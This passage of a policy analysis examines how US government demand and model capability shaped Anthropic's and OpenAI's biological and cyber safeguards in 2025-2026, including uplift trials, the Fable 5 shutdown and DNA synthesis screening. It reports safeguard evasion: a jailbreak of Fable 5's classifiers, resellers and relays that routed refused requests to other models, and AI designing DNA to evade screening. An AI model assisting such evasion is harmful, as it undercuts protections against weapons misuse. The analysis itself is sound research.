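| Designing DNA that works and evades screening | Never managed both | Both, for at least one pathogen | Below the line |

The planning result was on the acceptable side, so a company could have used it to justify avoiding the extra cost, but the result was imprecise. If the internet-only group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, for example, the ratio would have been about 3.2. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model over three days, also reported a substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon.

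Outsiders cannot tell whether any model could have reached the upper line for the planning trial. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out that five times 25% is 125%. Anthropic did not say whether a plan could score more than 100%, and it did not publish the grading rubric.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about fixing problems in complex laboratory work with viruses, often with a photograph to interpret. Experts scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, with access to the internet. Claude went from below the experts to well above them within a year, and OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already outscored the experts, the test could no longer show whether Opus 4 had crossed a new threshold. Ho and Berg argued that a low score on such tests is reassuring but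 a high one is ambiguous, because the questions leave out much of what makes real laboratory work difficult.

By contrast, Anthropic saw no sign of uplift in one small laboratory experiment in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. But both groups did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be a weaker barrier than many specialists believed. The pilot was too small and its procedures too simple to settle either point.

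Ho and Berg concluded that none of this was strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in raising its protections, because the tests could not rule it out either. That seems right, given how the company's rule was written. But it means Anthropic acted because it could not show the model was safe, which takes less evidence than showing it was dangerous.

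### Larger trials, after the decision

A bigger laboratory trial began a month after Anthropic switched on its safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the study, which the Forum funded with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. Active Site, a research group, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

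For eight weeks, 153 novices worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. About half had only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the safety classifiers off. These included Opus 4, the model that had led Anthropic to act.

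Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The people with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though chance could explain the difference. They also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. Across all the tasks combined, having a model made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

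These results are less alarming than specialists and skilled forecasters had expected. They had predicted that 27% of people with models would finish the central tasks, and 12% of those without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the trial gives some confidence that models did not have a large effect. But so few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were also beginners at using models, and 40% of those given access to them never uploaded a photograph of their work.

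The trial therefore weakens the case that Opus 4 was dangerous in a novice's hands, but it does not show that Anthropic's decision was a mistake, even if the safeguards turn out to have been early. The company's policy required it to rule out significant help from the model, and this trial could not have done so even if the results had been available in May.

Novices gained much more on work they could do at a computer. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those using AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The model users also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This is weak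 evidence about Anthropic's new classifiers, though, because only 11% of participants used Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, draws the same contrast between digital analysis and laboratory work. The 2026 results therefore lend some support to both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial of attack planning that covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. The trial compared people who wrote plans with a model, people who wrote them without one, and people who used a model to revise a plan they had already written. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. The trial confirmed a material improvement only for radiological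 weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

This result would be a reason for Amazon to put radiological weapons first if developers ranked dangers only by measured uplift. Anthropic's ranking also depends on severity, so a small or uncertain improvement in someone's ability to make a contagious virus could still be the greater danger. How much greater is a matter of judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

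### What the AI Action Plan requested

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3. The plan warned that AI could open new ways for malicious people to make harmful pathogens. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* identifies three requests in the plan's biosecurity section. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from sellers that screen orders and verify customers. The White House science office would help sellers share information about suspicious customers. CAISI would work with national-security agencies to build and maintain tests for national-security risks in AI models.

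Elsewhere, the plan asked CAISI to test frontier models in partnership with their developers and told agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. None of the provisions Hopkins lists would require a developer to install a classifier or withhold a model. Two of the three biosecurity requests were about DNA sellers and their customers. Even the testing was in some doubt, because the administration had proposed cutting the budgets of NIST and CAISI.

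The plan came too late to explain Anthropic's decision. OpenAI issued its first "High" rating in the month the plan appeared, but it had already described its safeguards and predicted that rating in June. The companies may still have guessed that the plan would cover biology. Biosecurity specialists had been lobbying for that, and Hopkins, who works at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, noted that several provisions matched her centre's recommendations. Anthropic later welcomed the plan's investment in biosecurity, writing that it was "heartened", but this doesn't show that the company had been waiting for official interest.

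### What happened when demand fell

Biological safeguards grew stronger in 2025 as models became more capable and the White House paid less attention. The clearest evidence that capability mattered comes from two models Anthropic released together. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 but kept Sonnet 4, which had done worse in the biological tests, under ASL-2. Official demand cannot explain the difference, because the same officials were in office and the same institutes were testing.

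No American law required either company to act. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the safety frameworks were voluntary. Other developers did much less. Ho and Berg could find no published information on biological testing by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, among seven companies, with such a trial. These large differences between companies facing the same weak government demand suggest that their own priorities mattered a good deal.

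Anthropic had also said it might withdraw the protections from Opus 4, and in February 2026 the laboratory trial provided some evidence for doing so. It kept them, and in July 2026 it applied ASL-3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 5, which it treated as able to help people make known biological or chemical weapons but not new ones. Its models had improved greatly by then, so a result from mid-2025 was a weak reason to relax the protections.

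A sceptic could reply that 2025 is too late to look for officials' influence. Companies published the first safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, when governments were pressing hardest for them. Anthropic also began paying outsiders to attack its classifiers in 2024, while the executive order was still in force. A policy that requires safeguards in cases of doubt was always likely to switch them on once models became good at biology. On this view, the important choice was to write such a rule for biology, and the safeguards switched on in 2025 simply followed from it.

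This objection is strong, and the dates in 2025 do not refute it. The earlier history counts against it, because Anthropic was testing for biological misuse before the White House asked for commitments. Official demand may have encouraged the company to turn its concern into a public promise, which is harder to abandon than a private intention, but it probably did not create the concern.

Some government demand also remained. The US and British institutes both tested Opus 4 before release, including for CBRN risks, and Anthropic promised each a nearly complete copy of its own assessment. AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards continued through that summer, and CAISI kept biosecurity among its subjects. So the companies still had officials to impress, though fewer of them worked in the White House and none could demand test results under the executive order. A stricter test of how government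 demand affects investment in safeguards would require a period when both institutes lost interest in biology, which has not happened.

Companies may have expected the White House to regain interest in biosecurity, since the first Trump administration had published a National Biodefense Strategy in 2018. By August 2026 the White House was reportedly starting a new initiative on biological risks. This expectation could explain why a company kept its safeguards ready. It explains less well why Anthropic began paying to run classifiers on every Opus 4 conversation in May 2025, when it could have finished developing them and waited to turn them on.

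Anthropic's actions when that interest returned fit poorly with the idea that its safeguards follow government demand. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in August 2026, after researchers complained that the biological restrictions on the company's most powerful model were too strict, Anthropic loosened them. It may have removed only false alarms, in which case attackers gained nothing. But it made the change in response to users, while officials were becoming more worried about biology.

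Current US government demand therefore poorly explains what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. The year's events are much weaker evidence on whether the companies formed their own view of the danger or took it from specialists who had also advised the government. SecureBio, whose co-founder Kevin Esvelt had helped alarm the White House in 2023, wrote the virology test and helped build several of Anthropic's other biological tests. The Frontier Model Forum shared the virology test among the major developers. The specialists who advised the companies stayed after the government's own biosecurity experts left, so safeguards that depended on their advice would also have kept growing.

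## Washington's turn to cyber risk in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A limited group of companies tried it first, and major companies among them warned that it could endanger critical US infrastructure. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts how officials who had been wary of regulating AI began to talk about restricting it. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove that a model was safe before releasing it, as drug companies must. Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who dismisses most such fears as hypothetical, accepted that the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side".

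2026 is therefore a test of whether biological safeguards weaken when government demand shifts to another danger. The test is imperfect because the models' hacking ability rose sharply before demand shifted.

### An order about hacking

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on whether their "advanced cyber capabilities" pass a threshold in a classified testing process. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help officials choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. A rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90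 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order does not mention biology. It keeps only one of the three dangers in the Biden order's definition, cyberattacks. Most of its other provisions also concern computer security, including the defence of federal networks, a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, and the prosecution of hackers who use AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security.

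The order does not mention CAISI either. It tells the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST. CAISI, as part of NIST, could contribute that way, but it has no role of its own. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that officials made CAISI take down an announcement of its May testing agreements while the White House was working out the order. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026).

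This matters for biology because CAISI was the testing body whose remit included biosecurity. The order therefore left biology out of its definition of a dangerous model and gave the main decision to an agency that specialises in signals and computer networks.

### Nineteen days offline

A week after the signing, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

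Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials were alarmed because researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work that its classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

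Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, in close consultation with the government. The classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which inconveniences programmers who pay for the model. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

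OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI objected to making this "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), but said it was the best way to work with the administration towards wider access. De Mooy says the restricted release lasted two weeks and complains that nobody has published the criteria for choosing the approved organisations, which numbered roughly 100 by early August.

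### Does the review framework cover biology?

The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in early August, within days of the order's deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, described it as a way to test models' hacking abilities. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and cited a source who said it relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for American Progress considered it voluntary in name only in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

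The framework, as far as is public, does not cover biology. Officials could still examine it informally, because a model good enough at software to qualify will probably be good at science too, and they could ask it about pathogens during the 30 days they have it. Anthropic also promised early access to any model that advances the frontier "in areas relevant to national security", a broader category than the order's. But the order's definition excludes models that are exceptional at biology and ordinary at hacking, such as the specialised tools that design proteins and genomes. Biden's order had covered those tools through its lower computing threshold.

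A review that began with cyber risks might also make companies less willing to disclose biological ones. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on whatever they happen to notice. They argue that after the June restrictions, executives who found dangerous biological abilities in an unreleased model might hesitate to tell the government, since no rule requires them to report it.

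### Which cyber safeguards came first

The table sets the government's moves beside those of the two developers.

| 2026 | US government | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | Officials take an interest in Mythos after companies warn about it | Anthropic has already limited Mythos to selected companies |
| Late April to early June | The White House drafts its order and consults Anthropic | Anthropic doubles the staff working on cyber safeguards |
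| 2 June | Trump signs the order | |
| 9 June | | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with its strictest cyber safeguards so far and almost all biology blocked |
| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic suspends both |
| 26 June | Approval for some US organisations to use Mythos 5 | OpenAI confirms a limited release of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | Export controls end | Anthropic announces its new cyber classifier |
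| Early August | The review framework is complete | Anthropic loosens Fable 5's biological classifier |

Anthropic had set up vetted access for cyber work before the official demand. Officials learned how serious Mythos was largely because companies were already testing it under that arrangement.

It is harder to tell why Anthropic added staff. It moved people from various teams in the month before the 9 June launch, so most of the transfers probably came before the order. But Anthropic says that by 30 June it had spent ten weeks working with the government on the approach the order took, which means the talks began around 21 April. Anthropic therefore knew both what its model could do and what officials were worried about when it moved the staff, and either would have been enough reason to move them.

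Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 block requests that are clearly harmful and those that could serve either attack or defence. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", so that an attacker who finds a minor way past the classifiers will usually reach only those. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would annoy legitimate users. By June, the commercial case for weaker safeguards on cyber than on biology no longer prevailed, at least at Anthropic.

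The new classifier that ended the shutdown is the clearest response to government demand in either field. Fable 5 was no better at hacking on 30 June than on 9 June, and Anthropic had concluded that the reported technique was not dangerous. The only major change was that the government had taken Anthropic's two best models off the market.

Anthropic also began drafting a severity score for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, because developers and governments had no agreed way to say how serious a given jailbreak was. The draft has four parts: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first part, since weaker models could do the same. A shared score might have spared Anthropic the shutdown,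 so the company has a strong interest in making its safeguards easier for officials to judge. But that interest arose after officials became alarmed, and it concerns how safeguards are measured more than which danger they should address.

### Biology on the same model

Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after an order that did not address biology, and gave it stricter biological restrictions than any earlier Claude model. A classifier flagged almost every biology question and passed it to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's tests showed that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. Anthropic had not yet built a classifier precise enough to separate dangerous questions from ordinary ones, so it restricted nearly all biology questions rather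 than delay the model's general release by weeks or months.

So the blanket restriction was partly a commercial choice, because it let Anthropic sell the model to everyone else while biologists waited. It still shows that Anthropic was unwilling to release the model's full biological abilities without safeguards, in a month when the government was focused on hacking.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that researchers had complained about the restrictions, and Anthropic loosened them on 7 August. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, with advice from internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model, Claude Opus 5, about 85% less often. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain their symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests involving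 virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unavailable for most professional research and drug development.

The classifier intervened 85% less often, but that figure doesn't measure how much protection was lost. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rate for the requests that got through. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the classifier intervened less often, but they have to rely on the company's word that it protects as well as before.

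Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field access to Mythos and other models with looser biological safeguards. The company had taken the same approach to cyber a few months earlier, offering a restricted model to the public and a less restricted one to people it had checked, although in that case the government helped decide who received access.

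The reasons Anthropic gave in August also show a change in the attackers it had in mind. In 2025 its safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. For Fable 5 it cited the 2026 threat assessment, in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This shift towards the threats that agencies name could mean that Anthropic was following their lead, but its models had also become useful to specialists, which gave it a new reason to worry about skilled attackers.

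### Scientists using resold accounts

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. The scientists got around the company's regional restrictions, in several cases through resellers or relays that disguised where requests came from.

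| Subject | What Claude did | Did the classifiers stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, for a project at a military institute | Refused the original grant application, but later edited research documents | Yes at first, though the platform then sent refused requests to other companies' models |
| Adapting avian influenza to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | They confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
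| Immune evasion in the family of viruses that includes smallpox | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | No, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
| A collection of animal venoms and a system for designing new ones | Helped to build both | Largely not |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports | Largely not |

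In the first two cases, Anthropic's classifiers kept its more capable models away from the most dangerous work, as intended. But one company's refusal is less effective when a reseller can automatically pass the question to another company. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days of Anthropic banning its accounts. The classifiers did not intervene in the toxin cases because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential. These users were experts working on new molecules that might also become medicines.

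The five cases do not show that anyone was building a weapon, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. It calls the cases evidence of risky research linked to "state actors of concern" rather than of an imminent threat. When it reviewed 30 days of activity connected to institutions of adversary states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and techniques, which protects the scientists but prevents anyone else from checking its judgement. None of the five cases involved Fable 5 or Mythos, so they do not test the company's strictest safeguards.

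The cases also suit Anthropic's interests. It wants to keep users in certain countries off its service, and it was building a trusted-access programme when it concluded from the toxin cases that only such access can make the most advanced biological abilities safe to offer. The details are still credible because some are awkward for the company. It failed to keep a banned operator out, and Claude wrote much of the code that sent refused questions elsewhere.

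Governments once held most of the knowledge about would-be attackers, as Anthropic had acknowledged. Here the company found suspicious research by monitoring its own users, then told the authorities what it had learned about the chikungunya platform. The direction in which the information travelled matters to the question of who influences whom, because a developer with such evidence has less need to wait for an official to say that biology is dangerous.

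### Who brought biology back

Official interest in biology revived over the summer. In July the White House issued a policy that ended federal funding for certain high-risk research on pathogens. Under the policy, the White House science office is to convene an interagency group to monitor developments in AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy requires little of AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that it generally does not cover purely computational work, including the development of biological models, unless a country or other entity of concern is involved.

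In August, the White House started an initiative on biological risk involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health department official. The Philadelphia Inquirer, which relays Politico's report of the initiative, also cites one anonymous person describing a recent series of briefings on biological risks between OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies. OpenAI did not dispute the close contact, and said the administration had "increasingly prioritized this important issue" as AI improved.

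OpenAI had been raising the subject for more than a year. According to Telecomlive's *OpenAI says it has briefed White House on new AI model*, the company briefed the administration in the summer of 2025, when it expected its models to reach its "High" rating, and again in May 2026 about its Rosalind biodefence programme. Both briefings came before the August initiative, so OpenAI is more likely to have prompted the White House than the reverse, though officials may have asked for the later meetings. OpenAI also wanted government bodies to use Rosalind, and a White House worried about pandemics is a better customer for a biodefence model.

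Mythos probably helped too, because officials who had seen one predicted danger arrive had reason to take the next more seriously. The cybersecurity office's part in the biological initiative suggests that the White House had come to link the two concerns. In July, Leicht and Phillips-Robins had named biology as a likely source of the next such shock. They pointed out that it would be harder to handle, because a company can repair software in weeks while vaccines and stockpiles take much longer.

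The revival had support outside the administration. In a September survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 70% of more than 100 national-security experts thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. Their main fear was a pandemic rather than a chemical attack, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive has defended a similar ranking since 2023. It is hard to say whether the experts reached theirs independently, because so much of the public evidence comes from AI companies.

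By November the White House had also released its overdue policy on synthesis screening, which puts duties on DNA sellers and their customers but not necessarily on AI developers.

### Did biology lose ground?

Effort shifted to cyber risk in 2026. That spring, Anthropic doubled one team by transferring staff from others, but it has not said whether any of them had worked on biological safeguards. If some had, biological safeguards lost staff. This is the best available evidence that the shift drew resources away from biological safeguards, and it shows only that this may have happened.

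Biological safeguards did not weaken in the way the compliance explanation predicts. Anthropic blocked more biology in June than ever before, while official attention was on hacking, and its August loosening, as noted, went against the trend in official interest. OpenAI also kept working on biology. The Congressional Research Service reports that the company was offering up to $50,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Both companies kept biology on their lists of major dangers. The risk framework OpenAI published in May covers CBRN weapons alongside cyberattacks, and the policy Anthropic proposed to governments in June, the month of the cyber order, put biological weapons first.

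Anthropic's new work also covered dangers beyond the two that officials were discussing. After finding users in China, Russia and Yemen who were developing software for rockets, drones and other conventional weapons, it launched classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. Anthropic attributes this improvement to its own investigations.

For cyber as a whole, the effect of government demand cannot be separated from the effect of AI capability, because the same model produced both. The danger was also real. In the same September report, Anthropic describes a hacker it linked to Russian espionage, who targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI to rebuild malware automatically whenever security software detected it. A developer that saw this on its own service would have strengthened its cyber safeguards under any government.

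Two narrower comparisons are more useful. Between 9 and 30 June, official demand rose sharply while the model stayed the same, and Anthropic added a safeguard it did not think the evidence required. In biology, the models improved and Anthropic imposed its broadest restrictions yet, although the June order included no biological requirements. Government pressure can therefore change a particular safeguard within weeks, but Anthropic also adopted strong safeguards without it. The biology comparison is less clear-cut, because CAISI was still testing for biological risks and Anthropic may have expected officials to return to the subject. The June comparison depended on an unusual demand, an order that shut down a company's main product, and the government has never used that power over biology.

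## Developers' call for mandatory DNA synthesis screening

The day after President Trump signed his June 2026 order on hacking, which did not cover biology, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress for a law to help prevent biological attacks. The law would require every company that sells made-to-order DNA and RNA in the United States to carry out synthesis screening. Here the developers made the request, whereas most accounts of official influence start with a request from the government. Another industry would have to run the safeguard they wanted.

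### How screening works

A laboratory can order DNA by sending its sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. A company that screens orders first uses software to look for "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds one, the company checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want it. Under the 2024 US rules, sellers also had to report suspicious orders, keep records, protect their computer systems and declare their compliance (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025).

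Screening can stop an attack that a chatbot's refusal did not, because an attacker who wants to build a virus from its sequence needs the DNA as well as the instructions. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists showed that a virus could be built this way by making poliovirus chemically. A refusal withholds only the instructions, and only until the user finds another source. For example, the operator of the chikungunya platform that Anthropic banned had automatically rerouted refused requests to other companies' models. But a DNA seller sees the order whichever model the buyer consulted, including models that anyone can download and run without safeguards.

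A buyer can evade screening by ordering short fragments from several companies and joining them, so that no seller sees anything alarming. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that screening only gene-length orders is no longer adequate because of new techniques for assembling genomes from short fragments. They add that AI agents may be able to defeat many current screening methods unless screening software developers patch them. All three work for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, so the admission goes against their interest. They also say they might one day have to give screening a lower priority.

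In 2025, Anthropic was testing whether its own models could design DNA that evades screening. A year later, its chief executive asked Congress to make screening mandatory.

### Why voluntary screening leaves gaps

Synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards. Many of the largest sellers screen their orders, but no American law requires them to. An attacker therefore needs to find only one company that does not screen, and such a company has a commercial advantage because it saves on software and staff. Buyers can also avoid the sellers' screening by printing DNA in their own laboratories with benchtop synthesisers.

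Opponents of mandatory screening argue that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that smaller companies would struggle with the costs, according to Quartz. The first objection also applies to voluntary screening, which requires the same decision. The second is more serious, since a rule that large companies already satisfy could hurt their smaller competitors. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, among the main policy challenges.

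### A framework that lapsed

The first binding American rules on DNA synthesis screening grew out of Biden's Executive Order 14110, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The White House science office released its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 29 April 2024. The framework regulated sellers indirectly, by requiring researchers with federal life sciences funding to spend that money only with sellers that followed its rules. Sellers could attest to their own compliance.

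Trump had already revoked the order behind the framework when parts of it were due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later he signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, which gave the science office 90 days, until early August, to revise or replace the framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page run by the health department's preparedness office, carried a notice that a new version was coming. None came for more than a year. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether the science office had revised or replaced the framework, according to Legis1 (2026).

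The loss of the White House's biosecurity staff is a more likely cause of the delay than opposition to screening, though no official has said so. Trump had ordered the revision, and his AI Action Plan endorsed screening in July 2025.

The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter system. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.) Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through a service that NIST has verified, check their customers, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified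 service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A later administration could also rewrite it, and NIST's duties depend on available funding. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, gives the views of several specialists. Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy but pointed out that an attacker could still order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the benchtop machines that laboratories already own, because the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to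 buy them back. She also noted that scientists can alter a pathogen's DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

### The letter to Congress

The letter came out on 3 June 2026, ten months after the missed deadline and five months before the new policy. Two think tanks, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress, organised it. NSCEB (2026), the congressional commission on emerging biotechnology, counted 69 signatories that week, and more joined later.

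Besides Amodei, the signatories from AI companies included Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI) and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists no signatories from xAI. Executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make synthetic DNA, also signed, as did former White House biosecurity officials, prominent biologists and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*.

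The signatories asked Congress to act during its current session to require DNA sellers and makers of synthesis machines to check orders for sequences of concern and verify that customers were legitimate. Sellers would also have to record what they had made, so that investigators could trace a weapon to its source even if each fragment had looked harmless when ordered. The signatories suggested that states consider similar requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

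They did not ask for rules on AI models. They wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", and called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". They were more confident about the trend, arguing that most attackers had lacked the knowledge to use biological weapons and that AI could weaken this barrier. This is a more cautious case than Anthropic and OpenAI have made in their own publications, perhaps because it had to satisfy people who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

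### What Congress has done

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill that would do most of what the letter's signatories wanted. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), dated 29 January, would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, regardless of who funded the research.

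The bill would require sellers to screen orders and customers. Sellers could submit information about suspicious orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy, which would help catch a buyer who split an order between companies. Auditors would check the sellers' work, and testers would try to slip dangerous orders past the sellers at random intervals. A company that broke the screening rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages, and an individual up to $500,000. To limit the burden, the bill allows faster reviews for established institutions and exempts clearly harmless products from customer checks. The Commerce Department would have to update the rules at least every two years.

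The bill does not explicitly require sellers to keep records of their orders, one of the letter's two main requests. It also puts no duty on AI developers and does not mention artificial intelligence.

The House took a less strict approach in July, when it passed the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act. The bill would give NIST $5 million a year to develop standards with industry, universities and nonprofit groups. In *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee promotes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". A separate House bill on synthesis security, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists it as before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

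| Measure | Who would have to screen | How officials would check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework | Sellers to researchers spending federal life sciences money | Sellers vouch for themselves | Replaced in November 2026 |
| November 2026 policy | Suppliers to recipients of federal life sciences funding | NIST verifies screening services and tests suppliers | In full force from October 2027 |
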